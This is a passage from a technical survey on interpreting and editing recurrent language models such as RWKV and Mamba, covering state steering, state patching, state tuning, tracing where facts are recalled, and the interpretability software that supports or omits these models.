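Write scaling only changes the strength of what a token already wrote. A researcher can also introduce content that no token in the text wrote, by adding a matrix to the state, copying in the state from another text, or training the model's initial state.

### State steering

Paulo and colleagues define state steering in the same way as activation steering, with the recurrent state $s_\ell$ of layer $\ell$ in place of the residual stream:

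$$\Delta_\ell = \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid z] - \mathbb{E}[s_\ell \mid \neg z], \qquad s_\ell \leftarrow s_\ell + \alpha\Delta_\ell.$$

They average the state at the answer letter over two-choice questions, separately for answers with and without the behaviour $z$. The multipliers $\alpha$ usually lie between −3 and 3. In RWKV-5, $s_\ell$ is the matrix state of time mixing. Each Mamba block has two state tensors, one for the state space part and one for the convolution.

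The two prompts of a pair are the same up to the answer letter. RWKV-5's decay doesn't depend on the text, so everything from before the letter cancels in the subtraction, which leaves only the difference between two writes:

$$v_{+}^{\top}k_{+} - v_{-}^{\top}k_{-}.$$

The steering matrix is the average of these differences. In Mamba, the cancellation is not exact, because the answer letter also affects how much of the older content decays.

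State steering changed behaviour in both Mamba 2.8b and RWKV-5 7b. Combining it with activation steering usually had a slightly larger effect than one method alone, but less than the sum of the two. Paulo and colleagues suggest that this is because activation steering already changes the state. For survival instinct in Mamba, the combination was slightly weaker than one method alone.

But the combined effect of two independent methods could also be smaller than the sum of their separate effects, because a probability can't exceed 1. Suppose each method adds 1 to the log-odds of a behaviour that starts at 50 percent. Each alone raises it to 73 percent, a gain of 23 points, and both together raise it to 88 percent, a gain of 38 points rather than 46. Steering the stream while holding the states at their unsteered values would show how much of the steering effect passes through the state.

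Paulo and colleagues also steered stories written by RWKV-5 7b. They computed each steering matrix from a single pair of instructions and added it once, at the last token before the model's reply to "Tell me a story about dogs". With "Use French" minus "Write in English" and a multiplier of 0.5, the model wrote in French about a dog called Harry. With "Write about hate" minus "Write about love", it described sullen dogs with scorched fur.

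Stronger steering could make the output lose its topic. Steering with the difference between text-message and novel style at a multiplier of 1 produced a message about new AirPods that mentioned a dog only in the hashtag. At a multiplier of 2, the entire reply was "U ok?". These are single samples, with no count of how often the steering worked and no comparison with random matrices. Chance is unlikely to explain a switch to French, but it might explain a gloomy story.

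### How long one addition lasts

Activation steering usually adds its vector at every generated token. A single addition to the state can keep working because the layer carries it forward. If a researcher adds $\alpha\Delta$ to one layer's state after token $m$ and the layer's inputs stay the same, the difference at token $t$ is

$$S'_t - S_t = \alpha\,\Delta\,G_{m+1}G_{m+2}\cdots G_t,$$

where the $G_j$ are the layer's transitions. In RWKV-5, this multiplies each column of $\Delta$ by its own decay factor once per token:

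| Decay factor of the column | Left after 10 tokens | After 100 | After 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 35% | 0.003% | almost 0 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 37% | 0.7% |
| 0.999 | 99% | 90% | 61% |

The columns of the addition decay at different rates, so their relative sizes change. If the three columns start at equal size, the slowest to decay makes up 71 percent of what remains after 100 tokens. In RWKV-7, later tokens can also erase the addition, because the erasure term removes whatever the state returns for the removal key, whether that came from earlier tokens or from the addition.

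A story can stay in French after the added matrix has faded, because the French words the model generates are fed back in and also update the state. To check whether the French text alone is enough, a researcher could give the unsteered model the first French sentence and see whether it continues in French.

The calculation is exact only for a single layer with fixed inputs. Pióro, Wołczyk and colleagues (2024), in *State Soup*, measured how well it holds in a full model, the 64-layer Mamba-2.8b. They split each of 10,000 texts into three chunks of 100 tokens and processed the first two separately. They decayed the first chunk's state by the second chunk's transitions, then added the second chunk's state. The model predicted the third chunk better from this sum than from a plain average of the two states or from the second chunk's state alone, but worse than when it had read both chunks in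 order. The method misses the first chunk's effect on the inputs the upper layers receive while the model reads the second.

### Steering towards a named concept

Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, ran state edits on Mamba models with the controls that the story examples lack. They averaged, over 1,000 texts, how small changes in a layer's state affect the final residual stream. This gave them a direction in the state for each vocabulary token. To replace one concept with another, such as Canada with Brazil, they edited the state as follows:

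$$s \leftarrow s + |s\cdot a|\,(b-a),$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the directions of the old and new concepts, scaled to length 1. The absolute value makes the edit push towards the new concept whatever the sign of $s\cdot a$. They applied it at every prompt token in the middle half of the layers.

In Mamba-2, editing only the state put the new concept among the five most likely next tokens in 258 of 335 trials. Reversing the edit never succeeded, and neither did using random directions. An older method, which swaps the state's coordinates along the two directions, succeeded in 1 of 335 trials. A failed edit is therefore weak evidence that the state has no influence on the output.

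Making a model name a concept was easier than making it reason with one. In a second test, Wang and Reid replaced a concept that the model needed to reach the answer but that the question did not state. For a question about the language of an unnamed country, for example, they replaced Brazil with Mexico in the model's activations, so the right answer became Spanish. Editing only the state of Mamba-3 gave the requested answer in 16 of 90 trials. Editing the state and the residual stream together never did, and often made the model output the concept itself ("Mexico"). With an earlier version of the edit that lacked the absolute value, editing the state alone worked 12 times and editing both worked 14 times, so whether the two edits interfere depends on how they are made.

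Mamba-3 answered only 27 of the 90 original questions correctly, which limits how often any edit could work. The earlier edit, applied only to the state, succeeded once in 90 trials on both Mamba-1 and Mamba-2. A variant that left out the state's later effects within the same layer raised Mamba-1 to 7. Because results varied between Mamba versions, it is risky to assume that the numbers carry over to RWKV.

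### Replacing the whole state

A program can save the state of every layer after prompt A, load it into a fresh copy of the model and continue with text B. The output is exactly what the model would produce for A followed by B, because A affects later tokens only through the state. Hou and Yang's document search relies on this equivalence. In RWKV, the program has to copy the two token-shift vectors as well as the matrices, or the first token of B will be blended with the wrong neighbour.

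Swapping in the whole state from prompt A transfers its topic, language, facts and instructions all at once, so a change in the output shows only that A affects how the model continues B. Running the model on A and B joined together would have shown the same thing. A swap is more informative when the new state differs from what any single prompt would have produced, or when it replaces only part of the state.

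Pióro and colleagues had Mamba-2.8b process worked examples of simple tasks, such as finding antonyms or translating English words into French, and averaged the states from separate sequences. The averaged state did as well as or slightly better than processing the examples in one sequence when each sequence contained four examples, but worse when each contained only one.

They also built a library of states, each from 32 examples. Even when a new state came from as few as two examples, its nearest library state at layer 32 usually came from the same task. Averaging the two and using the result as the starting state improved the model's answers, especially when the new state came from few examples.

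In one case, they averaged a state from counting in English up to fourteen with a state from English–French translation, and the model continued with "quinze", French for fifteen. They had to weight the average to get this result and have not tested the effect quantitatively. If the effect holds up, it would be evidence that a state can carry separate pieces of information that the model can combine, and stronger evidence for this than a plain swap.

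Xiao replaced RWKV-7's starting state with one from his generative model. He blended a state for a story about perseverance with one for a story about a desert facing climate change, then prompted RWKV-7 for a story about perseverance. He reports that the story combined both themes. The prompt didn't mention a desert, so that theme presumably came from the state.

### Patching one part of the state

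Activation patching can be applied to the state by copying part of it between two runs that differ in one detail. Wang and colleagues did this in Mamba with sequences of the form A B … A, where the model should predict B after the second A. The other run had a different token in place of B. Just before the second A, they replaced one layer's state with that layer's state from the other run, and kept the change from spreading through the other layers' states. Replacing layer 17's state lowered the score for B the most, replacing layer 20's lowered it less, and replacing any other layer's had little effect.

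The two sequences differ in only one token, so the swap changes only what depends on that token, even though it replaces all of the layer's memory. Blocking the other states restricts the measurement to direct effects, so it would miss a layer that helps by passing information to another layer's state.

*Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba* (2024) edits one layer's state at chosen token positions while the model completes sentences such as "John and Mary went to the shop, and John gave a drink to". The paper reports that layer 39 moves information only into the last token position.

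The same approach would work for RWKV-6 and RWKV-7, where a program could swap the 64 × 64 matrix of one head. The unrolled sum would also make it possible to swap a single token's decayed write.

### Training the starting state

An RWKV model normally starts with a state of zeros. State tuning replaces the zeros with a matrix $S_0$, which is trained for a task by gradient descent while the model's weights stay frozen. The model then starts every prompt from this trained state. $S_0$ adds the term $S_0G_1G_2\cdots G_t$ to the unrolled sum, so the model reads it at later tokens in the same way it reads earlier text. Any 64 × 64 matrix is a sum of at most 64 outer products, so the trained state in each head is equivalent to at most 64 extra writes. For the 1.5-billion-parameter RWKV-7, the matrices contain 3.1 million numbers, equal to about 0.2 percent of the model's parameter count.

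Liu, Li and Lin (2025), in *State Tuning*, describe this method for a 7-billion-parameter RWKV-7 and report large gains:

| Benchmark | Untuned | State tuning |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 69.1 | 76.0 |
| GSM8K (maths word problems) | 78.0 | 85.8 |
| WinoGrande (common sense) | 70.0 | 77.0 |
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 53.0 | 58.3 |

These gains are not established. A footnote says the benchmark is still running and only the baseline results are valid. All four state-tuning scores also equal the baseline multiplied by 1.1, to the printed decimal, and the conclusion says the method "meets its 10% target", so the figures look more like targets than measurements. The other methods in the paper enlarge the state or use a 70-billion-parameter model as a guide, so they would not test the state alone even if their scores were valid.

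An independent researcher claims on the funding site Manifund to have run small programs in the state of a frozen RWKV-7 with added adapters, but this is unverified.

The better evidence comes from Mamba. Kang, Galim and colleagues (2025), in *State-offset Tuning*, compared a trained initial state with other ways of adapting a model to a task. Prompt tuning trains vectors that stand in front of the text, and prefix tuning does the same at every layer. LoRA trains small changes to the weights. The table gives scores for writing database queries (Spider), summarising dialogues (SAMSum) and a set of language-understanding tasks (GLUE):

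| Method | Spider | SAMSum | GLUE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt tuning | 43.6 | 50.1 | 63.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 39.7 | 50.6 | 68.6 |
| Trained initial state | 51.8 | 50.0 | 77.4 |
| Constant state offset | 57.4 | 50.9 | 78.5 |
| LoRA | 56.3 | 50.5 | 78.3 |
| Training all weights | 66.2 | 51.2 | 80.5 |

On Spider and GLUE, the trained initial state beat both methods that train a prefix, and on GLUE it came within a point of LoRA. Changing only the state can therefore adapt a frozen model to a task, though the table has no score for the untuned model. The SAMSum scores are too close to separate the methods. The initial state came last on SAMSum, despite the paper's claim that all state-based methods beat the prompt-based ones.

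Kang and colleagues argue that a trained prefix can only affect later tokens by changing the initial state, so training that state directly is at least as expressive. Training the state could therefore do better, but gradient descent may not find a better solution, as the SAMSum result shows.

They also point out that the initial state's contribution shrinks with every transition. Their method avoids this by adding a trained offset each time the layer reads the state, without changing the state. Its higher scores are consistent with fading being a problem for trained initial states, but they are not direct evidence of it, because adding a constant to every read is a different intervention, closer to activation steering inside the layer. If fading is the cause, the gap between the two methods' scores should grow with the length of the text.

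## Tracing facts and circuits through recurrent layers

Editing a state shows that it can influence the output, but finding a circuit, the set of parts of a model that together perform a task, also requires working out where and when each part acts. In a transformer, researchers can patch the residual stream at one layer and one token position at a time, and a vector's position is also the time at which the model computed it. A recurrent state doesn't keep token positions separate in this way, because the state after token 40 mixes what the layer wrote at all 40 tokens. To trace a cause in the state, researchers therefore have to identify the layer, the token at which the layer wrote it, and the time at which it matters.

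Suppose that one RWKV-6 layer writes a name to its state at token 4 and reads it once, at token 9. Copying in the state from a run with a different name changes the answer if the researcher does it after any of tokens 4 to 8. After token 3 the name isn't there yet, and after token 9 the change comes too late. A successful patch after token 6 therefore places the name in that layer, but it doesn't show which token wrote it or which token will read it. The researcher can find both by moving the patch along the text, or can replace only what token $m$ wrote:

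$$S_t \leftarrow S_t + \big(v_m'^{\top}k_m' - v_m^{\top}k_m\big)\,G_{m+1}\cdots G_t,$$

where the primes mark values from the other run and the $G_j$ are the layer's transitions.

*MechInterp for Recurrent Computation*, presented at the ICML conference in 2026, traces circuits through time by switching off units for a limited window of time steps. It also estimates how strongly units influence each other at each moment by computing Jacobians, matrices that describe how a small change in the hidden state at one step alters the state at the next. On synthetic tasks with known mechanisms, the method recovered the working circuits with high precision. The paper's other networks are recurrent networks with anatomical constraints, trained on visual-behaviour data from the Allen Institute, a neuroscience organisation. None of its networks are language models. For one layer of a linear RNN with fixed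 inputs, the Jacobian is the transition $G_t$, so that part of the method would be exact. It would become approximate once a change passes through the layers above.

### Where a model recalls a fact

Peng and colleagues traced a single prompt through RWKV-4 and found that layer 20 carried the Eiffel Tower's location to later tokens. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* applied the same kind of test to 400 facts in the 2.8-billion-parameter Mamba and compared the model with Pythia, a transformer of the same size.

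Sharma, Atkinson and Bau corrupted each prompt by swapping its subject. Replacing Michael Jordan with Pelé, for example, changes the sport he professionally played from basketball to soccer. They then patched one internal vector at a time from the clean run into the corrupted one. With $p$ as the probability of the original answer, basketball, they scored each vector by its indirect effect:

$$\mathrm{IE} = \frac{p_{\text{patched}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}{p_{\text{clean}} - p_{\text{corrupted}}}.$$

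If the probability of "basketball" is 80 percent in the clean run, 10 percent in the corrupted run and 45 percent in the patched run, the patched vector restores half of the difference and scores 0.5. Swapping in a real name also avoids a weakness of the RWKV-4 trace, which corrupted the subject with noise and so may have pushed the model into states that it never reaches on ordinary text.

The residual stream had strong effects at two sites. Up to layer 46 of 64, the effect was concentrated at the last token of the subject's name. After layer 46, it jumped to about 1 at the last token of the prompt. Earlier work had found the same two sites in GPT models.

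The parts inside a layer matched those of a transformer less well. Sharma and colleagues restored the output of the convolution and state space part, which moves information between tokens, and found strong effects only at the prompt's last token, as with attention in GPT models. A transformer's feed-forward outputs matter at the subject instead. No part of a Mamba block behaved that way, though the gate came closest, with weak effects. Mamba combines both roles in a single block, so this difference may come from that design choice and not from recurrence.

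They also used their averaging method to block information from chosen tokens from reaching any later token, ten layers at a time, on 700 facts. Blocking the subject hurt recall in the early layers, where the model has to assemble a name that spans several tokens, and again in layers 43 to 48. The second region fits the jump after layer 46 that they had found by patching. Blocking the other words, which specify the relation, lowered the probability of the answer by up to 50 percent in early-middle layers.

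### Cutting the links to the last token

Endy and colleagues tested more directly which information the final token uses by cutting individual links between tokens. They used 672 facts that all their models had answered correctly. Cutting the links from the subject to the final token did the most consistent damage in the late-middle layers of Mamba, Mamba-2, Falcon-Mamba and GPT-2. Llama 3 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

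The other links divide the architectures:

| Links cut to the last token | Transformers | Mamba and Falcon-Mamba | Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the relation words | GPT-2 depends on them early, less so later | Matter in later layers | Matter in later layers |
| From the first token | Matter in nearly all models tested | Little effect | Little effect |
| From the last token itself | Little effect | Probability falls, then rises sharply | No strong dependence |

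When Endy and colleagues cut the last token's link to itself in the final nine layers of Mamba, the probability of the correct answer rose to nearly 1, whatever it had been before. They leave this unexplained. The cut may only make the model more confident in whatever it already ranked first. The test used only facts that the model got right, so greater confidence alone would look like better recall. Running the same cut on facts that the model gets wrong would distinguish greater confidence from better recall.

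They also tested whether the slow channels carry the subject, which can't be determined from decay values. They cut the links from the subject to the last token in only the slowest-decaying third of channels, or in only the fastest-decaying third. Cutting them in the slow third reproduced nearly the whole effect, while cutting them in the fast third had little or no effect.

This is good evidence that long-range recall goes through slow channels, but part of the result follows from the experiment's design. A channel that forgets within a few tokens retains almost no information about the subject by the end of the prompt, so cutting its link removes almost nothing. Adding random subsets of the slow third to the comparison would give more evidence about which slow channels hold facts.

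### Rewriting a fact in the weights

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing), a method from transformer research, changes a stored fact by treating a weight matrix $W$ as a table from keys to values. The key $k_*$ is the matrix's input at the last token of the subject, and gradient descent finds a value $v_*$ that makes the model give the new answer while disturbing unrelated facts as little as possible. The simplest update that maps one to the other is

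$$W' = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}.$$

This is the same correction as the delta rule behind RWKV-7's state update, but it changes the weights permanently, whereas RWKV-7 applies it to its state while processing input.

Sharma and colleagues applied ROME to three matrices in Mamba: the one that feeds the convolution and state space part ($W_a$), the one that feeds the gate ($W_g$), and the one that produces the block's output ($W_o$). They tried each matrix in every layer on 2,000 examples. For each edit, they checked whether the new answer became more likely than the old one, whether this also held in paraphrases, and whether neighbouring subjects kept their own answers. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three rates, so a single low rate lowers it sharply. For example, rates of 99, 95 and 10 percent give a score of 25 percent.

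All three matrices could be edited successfully across a range of early and middle layers, and edits to $W_o$ worked best. Edits to $W_g$ and $W_o$ worked less well after about layer 43, which makes sense if the subject's information has already moved to the last token by then. Edits to $W_a$ in early layers generalised poorly to paraphrases, and edits to $W_g$ failed abruptly at some middle layers.

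Editing $W_o$ worked better than editing the gate. Activation patching alone would have suggested the gate, because its effect was concentrated at the subject, like that of a transformer's feed-forward layers. Earlier research on transformers had also found that the site with the strongest patching effect isn't always the best one to edit.

A further experiment tested whether the step from subject to answer is simple. For each relation, such as the one between a company and its headquarters, Sharma and colleagues replaced the model's computation with a linear approximation,

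$$F(s) \approx \beta J s + b,$$

where $s$ is the subject's vector in a middle layer, $J$ is the average derivative over five examples, $b$ is an offset and $\beta$ is a scale. The approximation recovered more than half of the facts for 10 of 26 relations in Mamba and 11 of 26 in Pythia. Both models did badly on relations with many possible answers.

RWKV would be a useful comparison because it separates channel mixing from time mixing. The second matrix in channel mixing corresponds to the feed-forward matrix that ROME normally edits in a transformer. If that matrix's output mattered only at the subject, Mamba's merged block would probably explain why Mamba lacks this division of labour. The experiment would have to account for token shift, which makes the key at the end of a name depend on the last two tokens.

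### Picking the right name

Recalling a fact draws on the weights as well as the state, while tasks whose answer is in the prompt isolate how the state carries information. In *Investigating the Indirect Object Identification circuit in Mamba*, Ensign and Garriga-Alonso used prompts with three names. A prompt might introduce Isaac, Lucas and Lauren, then say that Lauren and Isaac gave a necklace to someone, so the right answer is Lucas. They chose the smallest Mamba model that did well on the task, which has 370 million parameters and 48 layers and was about 96 percent accurate.

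Patching one layer's input at a time with values from a prompt with a changed name had the largest effects in layers 0 and 39. Another experiment tested which layers move information between tokens. It replaced the inputs to the convolution in every layer with those from the changed prompt, then restored layers one at a time, always choosing the one that helped most, until accuracy reached about 90 percent. Layers 39 and 15 appeared in every set of restored layers, while layer 0 appeared in only 18 percent of them. Layer 0 therefore seems to transform each token in place and mostly doesn't move information between tokens.

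Ensign and Garriga-Alonso then looked inside layer 39 and patched each part of its convolution separately. The part that mattered was the one reaching back one token, at the position just after each name. The layer therefore writes a name to its state one token late. (They also found that the part reaching back three tokens was always zero in this model, probably because of a bug in Mamba's training code.)

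Editing what enters the state at that position could control the answer. The edit subtracted the current name's average input and added another name's, with a separate average over 50 to 100 examples for each name and each place in the prompt. This moved the model's preference to the new name more than 95 percent of the time. The averages for the first three name positions were interchangeable, but those for the fourth and fifth, where a name appears for the second time, were much less so. The convolution can't distinguish a first mention from a second, so an earlier layer must have marked the repeated names.

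To map the rest of the circuit, they used edge attribution patching, which estimates the effect of every connection between layers from gradients. If $o_i$ is layer $i$'s output, $o_i'$ the same output for the changed prompt, and $g_j$ the gradient of the score with respect to layer $j$'s input, the estimated effect of replacing that connection is

$$(o_i' - o_i)\cdot g_j.$$

The 48 layers, the embedding and the output have 1,225 connections between them, and testing each one exactly takes a separate run of the model. Gradients give estimates for all of them at once. Ensign and Garriga-Alonso kept a separate estimate for each token, which makes 24,500 estimates for a 20-token prompt.

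These connections all run between layers at a single token, though. Information moves from one token to another inside a layer, where the attribution can't show it, so the convolution and the state still had to be tested separately. The attribution did support one conclusion from those tests, that layer 39 outputs its answer at the last token. Removing all of layer 39's outputs at other tokens lowered the accuracy of one set of connections only from 85.2 to 83.8 percent.

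### Writing one token late

Wang and colleagues found the same delay in the 130-million-parameter Mamba, on the A B … A sequences where swapping layer 17's state had the largest effect. That swap lowered the score for B by 8.1 to 10.2 points, depending on the distance between the two As. They then replaced that layer's input to the state at one token at a time. Replacing it at the token after B lowered the score by 9.1 to 16.8 points, while replacing it at B had no effect. Tracing one step further back, they found that the convolution had gathered both A and B into the token after B.

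The results also leave some doubt that layers 17 and 20 account for nearly all of the effect. At distances of 64 and 128 tokens, replacing layer 12's state lowered the score by 2.2 and 1.9 points, compared with 1.0 and 0.7 for layer 20. At 8 and 32 tokens, replacing it raised the score, so layer 12 may help only over long distances, or the measurement may be noisy.

Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*, trained small models from scratch on a similar task. Each sequence lists 32 key-value pairs and then repeats one key, and the model must give that key's value. They corrupted the original key in the list, then restored the vector entering the second layer at either the value or the final query. The table gives the percent probability of the right answer for models with 256 channels. The Based model alternates short convolutions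 with linear attention.

| Model | Untouched | Key corrupted | Restored at the value | Restored at the query |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |

In the transformer and Based, the first layer attaches the key to its value, and the second layer looks up the value. In Mamba and DeltaNet, the query already holds the answer when it enters the second layer, so the first layer has done both steps. The best models of both kinds score 85 percent or more, so accuracy alone would not reveal this difference.

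Patching inside the Mamba layers showed how one layer can do the task. In nine of the ten models that had learned it, the first layer's convolution carried the key past its value to the next key in the list. The remaining model moved the key to the value in its second layer. So Mamba also links key and value before the lookup, using the convolution to link them and the state for the lookup.

The late write appeared in two pretrained models and in small models trained on synthetic data, and none of the three groups could explain it. It does not seem necessary. Arora and colleagues shortened Mamba's convolution from its usual width of 4 and found that the model still learned the task at width 2, though not at width 1 or without a convolution. At width 2, the convolution reaches back only one token, which is too short to carry a key past its value to the next key, so a one-layer solution would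 have to link the pair at the value itself.

The circuit also depends on the task. In a harder version, Associative Treecall, a random grammar generates the text and a varying number of tokens can separate a key from its value. Mamba did best of the architectures. Without its convolution, it still scored 93.4 percent at 256 channels, ahead of Based at 92.2. This time, restoring the vector at the value repaired most of the damage, and Mamba had learned the transformer's two-layer solution. A circuit found on one synthetic task is therefore weak evidence about how a language model with the same architecture handles real text.

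### Similar features in different architectures

Circuits that differ in this way can still work with much the same information. Wang and colleagues compared the features that sparse autoencoders find in Mamba's residual stream with those in a 160-million-parameter Pythia. They ran both models on a million tokens of web text and, for each Pythia feature $i$, took its highest correlation with any Mamba feature:

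$$\rho_i = \max_j\ \mathrm{corr}\big(f_i^{\text{Pythia}},\, f_j^{\text{Mamba}}\big).$$

The average was 0.74. That number needs a reference point, because autoencoders don't find exactly the same features twice even in one model.

| Comparison with Pythia's features | Average highest correlation |
|---|---|
| A second set of autoencoders on the same Pythia | 0.81 |
| Autoencoders on a Pythia trained from a different random seed | 0.76 |
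| Autoencoders on Mamba | 0.74 |

Changing the architecture lowers feature similarity by only 0.02 more than retraining the same transformer does. Comparing individual neurons instead of features showed almost no similarity. Matching features tended to lie at the same relative depth, so a feature from layer 5 of Pythia's 12 usually had its counterpart near layer 10 of Mamba's 24.

Much of the agreement comes from simple features. Pairs with a correlation near 1 mostly respond to a single token, such as a punctuation mark or a digit, which any model that predicts text needs to represent. Wang and colleagues had GPT-4o rate each feature's complexity, and more complex features matched less well in both Mamba and the reseeded Pythia. They argue that subtracting one correlation from the other cancels the effect of complexity. More than 60 percent of features had nearly the same correlation in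 both comparisons. Features with a correlation below about 0.2 mostly had no recognisable meaning.

They repeated the comparison on the 169-million-parameter RWKV-4 and found slightly lower correlations than for Mamba. They attributed the difference to the training of the autoencoders or to unknown factors, and they don't claim that RWKV is less like a transformer than Mamba is.

### What carries over to RWKV

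The feature comparison and the Eiffel Tower trace both used RWKV-4. The studies of name selection, repeated sequences and key-value lists did not include RWKV, and neither did the ROME experiments or the link cuts. The trace does agree with the Mamba studies on roughly how deep in the network information crosses from earlier tokens to the last one:

| Model | Task | Layers that carry the information | Share of depth |
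|---|---|---|---|
| RWKV-4, 430 million | One fact | 20 of 24 | 83% |
| Mamba, 2.8 billion | Facts | 43–50 of 64 | 67–78% |
| Mamba, 370 million | Choosing a name | 39 of 48 | 81% |
| Mamba, 130 million | Repeated sequence | 17 of 24 | 71% |

The studies don't all start numbering layers from the same point, which can shift a layer's percentage depth by about 4 points. RWKV-4's initial decay values also favour later layers as the carriers of information, and this pattern may not hold in RWKV-6 and RWKV-7.

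RWKV should tend to store a key-value pair A B when it reads B, whereas Mamba stores it one token later. RWKV's token shift acts much like a convolution of width 2, the narrowest that let Mamba learn the key-value task, so a layer has access to both A and B when it reads B. At the next token it still has access to B, but not to A unless a lower layer has already copied A forward.

State patching could test this prediction, which comes from the equations. A researcher would run RWKV-6 on A B … A and on the same sequence with a different token in place of B, then swap one token's write at a time between the two runs. The write at B and the one after it will both differ between the runs, because token shift puts part of B into the next token's value. The prediction holds if the swap at B changes the answer and the swap after it changes little. In RWKV-7, the swap would have to include the erasure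 step, since the two runs may also erase different things from the state.

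## Interpretability software and why most of it omits these models

Swapping one token's write between two runs is a short calculation once a program has the keys, values and transitions, but getting them is harder. A researcher can capture or replace the matching quantities in a transformer with a few lines of code in an existing library, but usually has to change the model's own code first when working on RWKV.

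### Why ordinary model code hides the state

Most experiments on the state need the state, the decay (with the erasure in RWKV-7), the key and value that make up the write, and the receptance that reads the state, for every layer and token. The software also has to let the researcher change these quantities while the model runs.

PyTorch, the library in which most researchers run language models, can attach a function to any module, meaning a named building block such as a linear layer. Each time the module runs, the function receives its input and output and can replace the output. In RWKV, linear layers produce the basic key, value and receptance, so a researcher can capture those this way. But the state after token 40 is a temporary value inside the time-mixing code, not the input or output of a module.

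Fast implementations make the state even harder to access because they compute the recurrence in a kernel, a compiled routine that runs on the graphics processor. The kernel takes the keys, values and decays of the whole text at once and returns the outputs and, at most, the final state. It overwrites each intermediate state with the next one, and it computes no attention matrix that a tool could capture instead.

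Transformers have a milder version of this problem. Many researchers load models through Hugging Face's library, which by default runs attention in a fast routine that doesn't return the attention weights. TransformerLens, a widely used interpretability tool, switches some models to a slower "eager" mode to get the weights, which causes small numerical differences, according to its documentation page *transformer_lens.model_bridge.supported_architectures package*. Hugging Face had already written that slower version of attention, but even plain code for a recurrence usually keeps the state in a local variable, so someone has to add a hook inside the loop.

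A researcher can get the state without touching that loop by feeding the model one token at a time. Hugging Face's RWKV class has an option that returns the last state, and saving it after every call gives the full history. To remove token $m$'s effect on the key-value matrices, the program can restore their values from before that token and keep the new token-shift vectors. Later tokens then read matrices that token $m$ has not written to, decayed or erased, while the token's own output stays the same. In RWKV-7, skipping only the write would leave the erasure in place. However, the saved states don't separate the write from the decay, and a 1,000-token text takes 1,000 calls.

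### What candle-mi offers for RWKV

candle-mi grew out of the program that Jacopin used for his RWKV-6 study. It rewrites the models in Rust with hooks built in, because Rust has no equivalent of PyTorch's module hooks. Three of its hooks are specific to RWKV: the state, the decay and the effective attention matrix. The decay hook covers every token, the state hook only the end of the input, and the library computes the effective attention only on request. Two separate calls change what a chosen token writes, one for state knockout and one for write scaling.

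According to its documentation, candle-mi 0.1.3 has 14 hook points for transformers, and researchers can change the model's values at all of them. It has only seven for RWKV models, and only the one at the token embedding allows changes. The residual stream before and after each layer is read-only, so these hooks can't be used for activation steering or activation patching between layers, although both methods apply to RWKV in principle. There are also no hooks on the key, value, receptance or time-mixing output. Researchers can therefore scale a write but can't see it, and the decay is read-only.

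For RWKV-6, a researcher can still work out a write from the state and decay hooks. Running the model on the first $m-1$ tokens and then on the first $m$ gives two states, and the rest is subtraction:

$$v_m^{\top}k_m = S_m - S_{m-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(w_m).$$

In RWKV-7, the same subtraction can't separate what a token wrote from what it erased, because the library has no hook for the erasure. Repeating the subtraction for every token of a 1,000-token text requires running the model on 1,000 prefixes, which takes 500,500 token steps instead of 1,000.

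candle-mi also reruns the whole text for every token it generates. Generating 100 tokens after a 100-token prompt takes 14,950 token steps, compared with 199 if the model continues from its saved state. Its documentation defends this choice because hooks can then observe how an intervention changes earlier positions at every step. As evidence, it reports a rhyming experiment in which recomputation rescued two more couplets out of 15, while a version with a cache rescued one. A difference of one couplet could easily be chance.

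Recomputation is also less useful in a linear RNN. If the researcher chooses the knockout before the run, the saved state already includes its effect, so continuing from that state gives the same result as recomputing, up to rounding. Recomputing is useful when the researcher decides to change an early token after the model has read past it.

The library's use of 32-bit numbers is easier to justify. Its developers compared the scores of candle-mi's RWKV-7 with those of a Python version, and the error on a graphics card was 0.027 in the 16-bit format bfloat16 and 0.000002 in 32 bits. An error of 0.027 in the difference between the scores of two equally likely tokens gives a KL divergence of about 0.00009, half the size of the smaller knockout effect that Jacopin measured in RWKV-6. Some of the error would cancel if the normal run and the knockout used the same format, but measuring effects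 this small still requires 32 bits.

Capturing all 194 hook points in a 1-billion-parameter Llama slowed it by only 11.5 percent on a graphics card. The main slowdown in studying a recurrence this way comes from giving up the fast kernel.

### Whether candle-mi is the only such tool

Mamba Lens, a port of TransformerLens to Mamba, lets researchers run a model and save its activations much as they would with a transformer. Its hooks cover points inside the Mamba block, from the output of the convolution to the state at the start of the text, and it does not require the fast kernels. The documentation of candle-mi describes candle-mi as, to its developers' knowledge, "the only MI toolkit with hook points for recurrent architectures" (MI stands for mechanistic interpretability). Taken literally, this is wrong, because Mamba Lens has them too.

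TransformerLens now covers Mamba too. The library used to rewrite every architecture inside one shared transformer implementation. *TransformerLens 3.0* (Larson, 2026) announced a switch to wrapping the original Hugging Face model. A small adapter for each architecture gives the model's modules standard names, so the same hooks work across architectures. The April 2026 release supported 48 architectures, including Mamba and Mamba-2, though Larson calls the support for state space and hybrid models "rough, proof-of-concept implementations".

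TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.generalized_components.ssm2_mixer module* describes the Mamba-2 component as an opaque wrapper around Hugging Face's code. It lists hooks on the input projection, the convolution, the inner normalisation and the block's output, but none on the state. During generation with a saved state, the convolution hook fires only while the model processes the prompt, so a program that needs the convolution's values for generated tokens has to run the full text again.

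The same module has a function that computes Mamba-2's effective attention matrix, recommended for texts of up to about 2,000 tokens. Its default setting can mislead because it leaves out the step size that scales each token's write. If two tokens both have a weight of 0.4 in the default matrix but have step sizes of 0.1 and 0.01, their actual weights are 0.04 and 0.004. An optional setting multiplies each column by its step size, which gives the weights that reproduce the output of the state space part, except for a direct term for the current token.

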